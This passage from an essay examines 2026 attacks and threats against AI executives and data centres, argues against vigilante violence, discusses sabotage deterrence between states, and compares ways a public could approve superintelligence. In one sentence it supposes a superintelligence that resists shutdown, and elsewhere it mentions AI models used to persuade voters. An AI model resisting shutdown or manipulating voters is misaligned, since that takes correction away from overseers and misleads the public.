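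The man faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. After a hearing on 8 July, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial.

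Police have also considered whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, though such a call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Two days after the firebombing, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's property, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence*. The motive is unclear. The shooter may have been copying the first attack, or may have had no interest in AI.

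In June the FBI announced it had disrupted a plot to attack a martial arts event outside the White House. Abrams includes the plot among her examples of anti-technology violence because one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres using up water, which is a weak connection to AI.

Threats are harder to count than attacks. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him for assaulting another member and had told the police he might be a danger to AI developers.

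Since then many of the reported threats have been against local officials. A township treasurer in Michigan resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a planned data centre, according to Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026). Gizchina also claims that threats and shootings led more than 500 local governments to restrict data centres. That explanation is hard to believe, because councils had plenty of ordinary reasons to restrict them, such as water, noise and angry voters.

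*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported in September that police were arresting residents at public meetings about data centres and that officials faced threats. An arrest at a meeting is not evidence of violence, since police can arrest someone for refusing to stop talking.

### How the events compare with de Garis's forecast

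De Garis correctly predicted that someone would try to burn an AI company's property and that its chief executive would be a target. If investigators are right about the Texan's motive, he acted out of fear for the survival of the species, which is also the motive de Garis gave the Terrans.

De Garis didn't foresee attacks on town councillors and treasurers, who have no part in designing AI. Their attackers may care only about a building site. He also expected violence to grow out of a mass movement with its own political parties, but nobody has shown that any organisation planned the attacks of 2026. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* says that two incidents "do not establish a unified movement".

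It is also unclear whether the violence is increasing. Axios saw "no clear trend" in April, while Abrams wrote in June that the trend was accelerating. The three April attacks fell within six days of each other. If three unrelated attacks happened on random days in a year, the chance of this would be about one in 1,200, so attackers may have been reacting to news of earlier attacks. But people noticed these three partly because they came so close together, and anyone who searches for clusters afterwards will find some.

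The attacks are weak evidence for de Garis's forecast of a world war. A few violent incidents would be likely whether or not he is right, because controversial technologies have attracted violence before without starting wars. Rarer developments, such as an armed organisation with thousands of members or a government that protected the attackers, would be strong evidence.

### Earlier attacks on technology

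The Luddites were English textile workers who, from 1811, smashed the machines they blamed for lower wages and lost work. They also murdered a mill owner. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and mechanisation continued.

Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, wanted to destroy industrial society. Between 1978 and 1995 he sent or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23. Personal computers and the internet spread across the world during the same years.

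The political scientist Mauro Lubrano draws on this history in *Stop the Machines* (2025), which shares its title with his book. He distinguishes between the fears that technology will take people's livelihoods, that it will cut them off from nature and each other, and that it will destroy humanity. Most people with these fears are peaceful. Lubrano reserves the term **anti-technology extremism** for the belief that modern technology as a whole is an intolerable threat and that violence against it is justified.

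Extremists of this kind see technology as one vast machine that nobody can reform, so they want to bring all of it down. They expect an apocalypse and act alone or in small cells. Lubrano finds these ideas among some anarchists, radical environmentalists who see people as nature's enemy, and fascists who think technology weakens the bond between a race and its land. But he considers these extremists "a fringe movement" and thinks ordinary police and intelligence work should be enough for now.

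The Texan, as investigators describe him, doesn't fit this account well. A person can fear that AI will cause extinction without opposing tractors or antibiotics. The National (2026) reports that experts at a July conference found recent attackers harder to classify than earlier ones. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, distinguishes extremists whose only aim is to destroy a technology from those who combine hostility to technology with another cause.

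*Beyond Misuse*, an article published in April by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, tries to explain why AI might produce violence outside these older movements. Abrams credits its framework to the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. The framework's main idea is an "accountability gap". When an algorithm denies someone a benefit, for example, no identifiable person made the decision, so the victim may target whoever is most visible, such as a councillor who approved a data centre.

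This is a plausible explanation for anger about jobs, benefits and electricity bills, but a poor one for anger about superintelligence, because the people trying to build it have said so publicly, under their own names. The article also offers categories for thinking about future attacks but doesn't claim to predict how many there will be. By October other researchers were asking the same question. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), for example, compares AI with causes that have led to terrorism in the past.

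### Does fear of technology lead to violence?

GNET quotes a 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. "Robust" usually means that a result held up under the researchers' checks, not that it is large. An association also doesn't show that the fear causes the support. Distrust of all institutions, for instance, could cause both.

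Support for violence is hard to measure. Researchers at Ohio State University, in *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence*, had an AI interviewer ask people what they meant by their answers. Many had taken "use of force" to mean legal action or removing a president from office. UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered* describes a 2022 paper that found that vague questions and inattentive respondents greatly inflate estimates of support. The 2022 paper's median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier research.

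Inattentive respondents can also make fear of technology seem linked to support for violence when it isn't. Suppose 2,000 people answer a survey carefully. Half fear technology, and 2% of each half support violence. Another 100 people agree with every statement without reading it. The survey will then show that about 11% of those who fear technology support violence, compared with 2% of the others, even though there was no link among the people who paid attention. Good researchers look for this problem, but the risk is still a reason to be careful with any single survey on the subject.

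Even a perfectly accurate measure of support for political violence would barely help predict attacks. If 3% of American adults support such violence, that is about eight million people. If 20 of them attacked an AI target in a year, which is more than the number of known attackers in 2026, that would be one supporter in 400,000.

Intimidation may be a more realistic danger than violence. In *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, Zilinsky reports that few people approved of physically harming a politician they disliked, but nearly 20% supported sharing the politician's location. A person who publishes an executive's address may not intend violence, but someone else could use the address to attack the executive.

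### If survival is at stake, is violence justified?

An attacker might reason that force is justified to stop a murder, that AI companies are risking the murder of everyone, and that force against the companies is therefore justified. Most opponents of superintelligence accept something close to the second claim but reject the conclusion.

Defending other people justifies force only when the danger is imminent, nothing milder would work, and the force would actually prevent the harm. An attack on an AI executive meets none of these conditions. Even Hubinger, who fears future systems, says the risk from current ones is low. Opponents can still vote, sue, strike, protest and lobby Congress, where a bill to ban superintelligence is already pending. If an attacker killed a chief executive, the board would appoint another, and rival companies would carry on.

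The attacker's reasoning would also justify violence by the other side. Andreessen describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder. If that were enough to justify force, a supporter of AI could attack legislators who proposed a ban, also believing that the attack would save lives.

People who feel certain that violence is necessary also have a reason to distrust that feeling. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic opponents of superintelligence, argued in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, that evolution left people prone to believe that breaking the rules would benefit everyone when it would mostly benefit themselves. Someone who concludes that a terrible act would save the world is therefore more likely to be mistaken than to have found a rare exception.

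PauseAI also objects to violence on principle. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* says that everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones". A movement that objects to companies endangering people without their consent can't consistently endanger the companies' staff and their families.

Some evidence suggests that violence hurts the cause it is meant to help. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. This comparison is weak evidence about how violence would affect a campaign to regulate an industry, because most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, and because movements may turn to violence because they are already losing. Omar Wasow's work on the American civil rights era is more relevant.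 He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

Violence would particularly set back opponents of superintelligence because they need governments to trust them. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch made a similar point in 2022 about people in his own field, some of whom hoped that a careful team would build AGI first and then use it to shut down every other project by force. Critch argued that such a plan does harm well before anyone carries it out, because it frightens rivals who hear of it into racing harder. Defenders of the plan answered that governments would not act in time. That may be true, but vigilantes justify themselves by saying the same about the police.

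### Sabotage between states

Yudkowsky supports some uses of force by governments. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that, to enforce an international ban, countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and critics accused him of encouraging violence. A government that publishes a rule, warns a violator and then acts differs from a man with a firebomb because other people can contest the rule and the decision. But bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that killed far more people than any lone attacker could.

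Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Since every country would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position.

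The earlier example of a race between two sides shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, a side that builds alone gains 4.5 on average. Suppose that a rival's sabotage works with probability *q* and that losing the project costs the builder 10. Building is worthwhile only if

4.5(1 − *q*) > 10*q*

so sabotage that worked more than 31% of the time would be enough to deter it.

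The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. In the example, a side that lets the other build alone loses 14.5 on average. Sabotage that works 31% of the time would reduce that expected loss by about 4.5. If a war would mean a loss of 100, sabotage is worth attempting only when the chance of starting one is below about 4.5%. A builder that thinks its rival fears war too much to act will not be deterred.

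Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. A government might not notice a breakthrough in algorithms at a rival's laboratory, or might mistake an ordinary training run for a bid for superintelligence and bomb it. Sabotage would usually only delay the project, and the owners could rebuild it underground. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's buildings show that commercial data centres are easy to damage in a war, but not that a country would start a war to stop an AI project.

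Deterrence by sabotage might still delay superintelligence, as many people want. But it would leave the decision with generals and intelligence agencies, who are no more likely than AI companies to ask the public first.

### Do warnings of extinction incite attacks?

After the firebombing, people in the industry and some of its critics asked whether apocalyptic warnings were partly to blame. Altman called criticism of AI valid but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Abrams argues that claims of existential risk may create an urgency that drives some people to violence, especially when the democratic process is slow. Her example of such a claim is Altman's statement to a Senate subcommittee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

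PauseAI had a stake in this argument because the accused man had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. According to PauseAI, he posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, and held no role in the group. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI called commentators "opportunistic" for using the attack to discredit the wider movement.

Warnings alone don't make people violent. In Quinnipiac's survey, 38% of adults, or roughly 100 million Americans, were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Very few have been accused of acting on that fear. If the defence is right about the Texan's psychosis, it may be impossible to know what he would have done had he never heard of AI risk, because a person who is losing touch with reality can fix on almost any frightening idea.

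A warning might still help such a person choose a target. That harm has to be weighed against the value of telling people about a danger to their lives. If public warnings reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million, they would save 8,000 lives on average. The warnings would also continue if campaigners stopped speaking, because many of the most alarming ones come from people who work at AI companies.

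How people phrase their warnings does matter. A researcher can say that a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, explain why the figure is uncertain and suggest a law. That is quite different from calling a named executive a mass murderer and posting a map to his house. It is reasonable to ask campaigners to avoid that kind of speech, and to ask companies not to use violent attacks as an excuse to avoid answering reasoned warnings.

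PauseAI argues that peaceful groups prevent violence by giving frightened people something useful to do, and that without them "isolated, desperate individuals" would act alone. This is plausible but hard to test, because the public hears about the one member of a Discord server whom police arrested, but not about anyone the other members may have talked out of violence.

### Treating critics as suspects

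The Soufan Center (2025) warned five months before the April attacks that individuals might soon target the AI industry. In December 2025 a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office through which American police forces share intelligence, sent other agencies an alert about data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*.

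The centre's analysts warned that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, and listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly. Their evidence included an anonymous wish to burn down data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They acknowledged having no specific information about any plan to attack a data centre in the area.

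The shots fired at Gibson's house four months later show that the concern had some basis, but not that monitoring angry comments would have helped. Suppose a million people complain about data centres online and ten of them are dangerous. A screening system that flags 90% of the dangerous people and only 1% of the others would flag nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless critics. Police would have to investigate more than a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one, and a real system would probably be much less accurate.

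Companies may also be watching their critics. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in September that Anthropic was building a system to follow anti-AI activism. An AI company has good reason to watch for threats, especially after police found a list of executives' addresses. But recording who threatens its staff is very different from recording who criticises its products, and a company that wants the public's trust should explain which it is doing.

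*Beyond Misuse* also raises the possibility of an attack by an insider, such as an AI researcher who comes to believe the work is monstrous. A company that responded by watching its most worried employees could frighten them out of speaking up. Coxon resigned and stated his objections in public, which is what a company should want a disillusioned researcher to do.

Several extremism researchers warn against confusing opposition to AI with violence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, considers PauseAI and Stop AI expressions of genuine public concern, not extremism. Lubrano thinks that heavy-handed security measures could confirm extremists' belief that the technological system is oppressive. *Beyond Misuse* predicts that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably speed up the turn to violence. Abrams recommends that investigators look for signs that a person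 intends violence, such as preparations for an attack, and ignore the person's opinions about AI.

### What the danger implies

Building superintelligence over public opposition may provoke more attacks, but that alone is a weak reason for companies to slow down. The attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes killed nobody, so the harm they did is small compared with either the benefits that proponents expect or the catastrophe that opponents fear. Slowing down in response to attacks would also reward the attackers and give supporters of AI a reason to attack regulators.

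But companies and governments can refuse to yield to threats and still slow down. The reasons for delay based on safety research, consent and democratic authority predate April 2026, and they are no worse because a criminal shares them. Companies and governments should do whatever they would have had good reason to do without the attacks. A council that was about to reject a data centre because of its water use should still reject it, and one that was about to approve it should still do so, with police protection if necessary.

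The attacks are a better argument for giving people peaceful ways to object. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes research finding that intense anger tends to increase support for undemocratic practices only among people who think politicians don't listen to them. The finding concerns attitudes, so it can't predict attacks any better than the study of technological fear can. But it fits the history of the Luddites, who had petitioned Parliament without success and could not legally form unions.

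Many Americans feel that their views on AI are ignored. Abrams cites surveys in which 17% trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres in June, and she suggests that these might relieve some of the pressure.

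Better channels for public opposition would not prevent all violence. A public hearing is unlikely to satisfy someone experiencing psychosis, and Indianapolis residents had been able to tell Gibson what they thought of the data centre before someone shot at his house. A hearing can also make people angrier if officials have already made up their minds. People who oppose superintelligence are more likely to rely on votes, lawsuits and public hearings if these give them a real chance of winning.

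## How a public could give or withhold approval

The Statement on Superintelligence makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition it calls for. It does not define the phrase, so a government that wanted to honour the condition would have to decide what it requires.

### What buy-in would have to specify

Anyone who claims that the public has approved superintelligence should be able to answer five questions:

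- Whose approval counts?
- What are they approving?
- How large a majority do they need?
- What should they know before they decide?
- Can they take their approval back?

Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build a system and what safeguards they use. If he is right, people could sensibly accept one superintelligent system, with published evidence of its safety and rules about who would control it, and reject another. Asking whether they approve of superintelligence in general might not capture that difference.

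Approval also means little if people can't withdraw it, and they couldn't withdraw it from a superintelligence that resisted shutdown. The public would therefore have to approve the work in stages, for instance before a developer trains a system and again before anyone uses it.

"Strong" presumably means more than a bare majority. In 1978 Austrians voted on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The No side won with 50.5% of more than three million votes, and the plant never opened. A majority that thin is enough to leave a machine switched off, since voters can change their minds later, but it would be a poor reason to switch on a superintelligence.

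### Six ways to ask

| Method | Whose approval | Of what | Margin | Information | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | A sample of adults | Whatever the pollster asks | No agreed threshold | A sentence or two | The next survey, without legal force |
| Election | Citizens who vote | A candidate's whole programme | Usually the most votes | A campaign | The next election |
| Legislation | Elected representatives | A detailed text | Usually a simple majority | Hearings and expert staff | Repeal |
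| Referendum | Citizens who vote | One question | Usually a simple majority | A campaign | Another referendum |
| Citizens' assembly | A small group, usually chosen by lot | A question from whoever convenes it | Set by its own rules | Days or weeks of evidence | Only if it meets again |
| Treaty ratification | Governments and legislatures | A negotiated text | Two thirds of the US Senate; other countries vary | Much as for legislation | Formal notice |

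Surveys are quick, but whoever commissions one can choose the question and the headline. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the Statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported unregulated development. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark's summary that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark appears to have counted everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people who weren't sure.

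Companies could exploit surveys too. Suppose the law defined strong buy-in as 60% support in a survey of 1,000 people, and true support was 58%. A single survey would reach 60% by luck about 10% of the time. A company that commissioned ten surveys and published only the one with the highest support would have a 65% chance of reaching 60%.

Legislators can approve something much more specific. In February 2015 British MPs voted 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that gives a child a little DNA from a third person. Expert panels had reviewed its safety and the fertility regulator had consulted the public. The regulator still has to license each case. This is fairly close to what the Statement asks for, although a mistake with the treatment would have harmed a few families, while a mistake with superintelligence could harm the whole world.

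A referendum would put the question to voters directly, but the US constitution doesn't provide for a national one. A treaty would bring in other countries, but 34 senators can block one in the United States, and the 17 least populous states, which have about 7% of the population, elect that many. Leaving a treaty is easier. President George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

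### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

None of these methods gives many people time to understand a difficult subject. Citizens' assemblies try to solve this by having a small group study the subject on everyone else's behalf. The city of Cambridge did this in 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different organisms.

The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing and warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". In July the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The vote was 5 to 4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

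The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He appointed nine residents, none of them a research scientist, including a public health nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. In his letter to the council, Cambridge City Manager (1976), Sullivan explained that he had decided against mixing supporters and opponents because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also decided against a panel of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find any without "preconceived views".

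The board could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and safety reports. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead, under rules slightly stricter than those of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council approved almost all the recommendations the next month, and even Vellucci voted for them.

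The extra rules gave laboratory technicians, who would be among the first people an escaped germ infected, seats on the committees that oversaw the work. The National Library of Medicine notes that everyone doing the work also had to have safety training. Cambridge kept monitoring the laboratories, so it had a way to notice if its approval turned out to be a mistake. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes former board members advising a new citizens' committee on how to do this monitoring.

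Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Praise from both sides is better evidence of the board's competence than its verdict is, since the winning side usually praises whoever decided in its favor.

The board did less well on whose approval it represented and what it was approving. Sullivan had picked its members himself, and people across the river in Boston had no say, although an escaped germ could have spread there. He asked the board only whether research in one class of laboratory might harm public health in Cambridge, not whether scientists should be creating new forms of life, a question that troubled some residents more. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate missed the danger that someone might deliberately misuse the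 technique.

Nine people are also too few to represent a large public. According to Mousicos, 58% of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. If the other 42% all supported it, supporters would be a majority of nine randomly chosen voters about 31% of the time. With 99 voters, the chance falls to about 5%.

### Panels on AI

Organisers have since run larger and more carefully designed panels on AI, though on easier questions. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a **deliberative poll**. Participants in such a poll answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The organisers compare the participants' answers with those of people who took no part. The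 change shows roughly how people's views would shift if they had time to consider the subject.

Most participants in each country thought that AI had a positive effect. Majorities also accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. We can learn very little about views on superintelligence from these results, because no one asked participants about a machine that could escape control. Meta also paid for the exercise and was free to ignore it. But the method could work for a harder question if someone with no stake in the answer chose the question and the experts.

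The People's Panel on AI, which met in Britain during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, was much smaller. Its organisers recruited 11 members of the public by lottery and had them follow a week of expert talks. The panel recommended a global body to govern AI that would include citizens as well as governments and experts. No government had promised to act on the recommendations.

Ireland gave a panel more influence. In 2017, 64% of a 99-person citizens' assembly voted to recommend allowing abortion for any reason. Parliament then put a constitutional change to the voters, and 66% approved it in 2018. A similar process for superintelligence could combine the strengths of several methods, with an assembly studying a specific proposal, legislators writing the law, and voters making the final decision.

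### What the proposals of 2026 would leave to the public

"Pacing the frontier" became the usual phrase for slowing AI down after an open letter of that name in July. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of capability. The proposals differ over who would have that control.

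| Proposal | Who would set the limits | Where the public or its representatives come in |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, July | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei's plan, November | Government, with outside evaluators | Congress passes the law |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | Developers, by agreement | "Society" decides, by no stated procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator, using independent verifiers | Congress passes the law |
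| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator that licenses each release | Congress passes the law |
| SAFE AI Act draft | A federal regulator with its own evaluators inside companies | Congress passes the law |

The employees who signed the open letter ask for the least. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want Washington to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. These would include "technical and governance tools", according to *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026). A public that wanted a slowdown now would still have to get someone to use them. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

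Amodei wants binding law and has outlined five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. He has suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Congress would decide whether to adopt such rules, so the public's representatives would have one decision at the start. But he rules out a general pause, so he isn't offering them the choice that many voters say they want.

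Altman and Brockman want developers to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it or what would happen to those that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is a little harsh, because the post ties the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do and suggests a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. But it doesn't say what score would count as a threshold, so the measure doesn't limit anything.

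The post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* similarly said in 2023 that people around the world should "democratically decide" on the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company did not know how they could. OpenAI later gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with methods. More than three years on, it still has no procedure through which the public could tell it to stop.

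The three bills have more force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but a superintelligence might do damage inside the company before the developer sought approval. The draft SAFE AI Act addresses this by having models tested before internal use too. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

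All three bills require a judgment about whether a model is dangerous but, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, not about whether the public wants it. If a company built a superintelligence that met the safety standards, the regulator could approve it while most voters still objected. The bills therefore do something towards meeting the Statement's first condition but almost nothing towards meeting its second. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar differs because members of Congress would vote directly on whether anyone may build superintelligence.

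Congress could add public approval to any of the three. It could let the regulator license models up to a stated level of capability and require a new vote of both houses for anything beyond it. Legislators would then have to approve superintelligence openly, as British MPs approved mitochondrial donation, and voters could punish them for it.

First, Congress would have to pass a bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that none of three Senate bills, including the one from Sanders, had a timetable for a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act draft has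 a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, who released an outline with two Democrats in November. But any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Could the big companies capture the process?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit even from strict rules if smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.01% of a $200 billion budget but 20% of a start-up's $100 million budget.

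Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but is suspicious for another reason, which is that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive offered to help set the pace. The strongest evidence for his suspicion came a month later, when *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

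The danger is real, but it is a reason to stop companies from writing the rules, since without a law they write all of them. Legislators can protect start-ups by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier. They can also have government employees set the standards and do the testing, as the SAFE AI Act draft does. Altman and Brockman's plan does the least to keep companies from writing the rules, because the companies would agree on the limits among themselves.

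### Could money or persuasion manufacture consent?

AI companies and their investors already spend heavily on politics. The group Leading the Future favours light regulation, and Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that favours stricter regulation. Hashim and colleagues expect spending on the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms.

Money may sway a referendum on superintelligence more than it sways a general election, because voters would have no party label to guide them. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had almost no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in American general elections, but did persuade people in votes on ballot measures. A citizens' assembly is harder to influence with money, because nobody knows who will sit on it until the organisers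 draw the names, and its members don't need donations to keep their seats.

Builders can also try to change people's minds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers hearing at the company that it had to "sell the public on AGI". Builders could even use their AI models to do some of the persuading. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive 19 language models were on political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. They found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

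Persuasion doesn't by itself invalidate consent, since every election involves it. During the Cambridge moratorium, Harvard scientists set up counters in the street and showed council representatives around their laboratories. The Harvard Crimson also mentions a local market with one booth for the research and another against it. Residents could hear both sides, and the review board questioned witnesses itself. A vote on superintelligence would need similar protections, including a ban on AI systems canvassing voters on behalf of their makers.

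Requiring two votes a year apart would also help. Kalla and Broockman found that when campaigns did persuade people early, the effect soon faded, so support that came mostly from a burst of advertising might not last until the second vote. Opponents would have to accept the same rules.

### Could the delay last for ever?

A temporary ban can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should if the government never has to reconsider it. Cambridge avoided this by giving its moratorium an end date, but the Statement doesn't include one. A law could require the government to reconsider, for example by holding a vote within six months of a favourable report from an independent scientific panel, and another every three years if the answer was no.

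The public might still refuse approval every time. Proponents would regard that as a tragedy, but the ban would last because people kept choosing it, and the builders could keep trying to convince them. It would be worse if a panel of scientists never reported. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting the panel a deadline and stating in advance what evidence of safety would be enough.

Slow procedures can also favour the builders, since development is legal until someone forbids it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect only after 18 months. If AI kept advancing at twice its old pace, as METR found it doing at Anthropic, developers would make what used to be three years' progress in that time. But the draft would let the commerce secretary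 issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. This is probably the best answer, because a temporary stop gives slower institutions time to decide.

### Could one country decide for the world?

American voters can't accept a risk on everyone else's behalf, so other countries would have to approve too, and the hard part is deciding how many.

Requiring every country's approval would give each one a veto. The treaty that bans all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and thirty years after it opened for signature several still haven't, including the United States and China. A less demanding rule might require approval from countries with two thirds of the world's population. No single country could then block superintelligence, but China and India could together, since they have about 35% of the world's people. The United States, with 4%, would have little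 formal influence over a technology that its own companies lead in developing. It would be unlikely to sign such an agreement unless it also had a veto over development on its own soil.

Many governments also don't represent their citizens, so counting governments is an imperfect way of counting people. A world citizens' assembly could partly make up for this. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by a lottery designed to reflect the world's population. A similar assembly on superintelligence would have about four members from the United States and nearly 20 from Africa. Its conclusions wouldn't bind anyone, but they could show whether informed people elsewhere share the American public's objections, which no survey has yet established.
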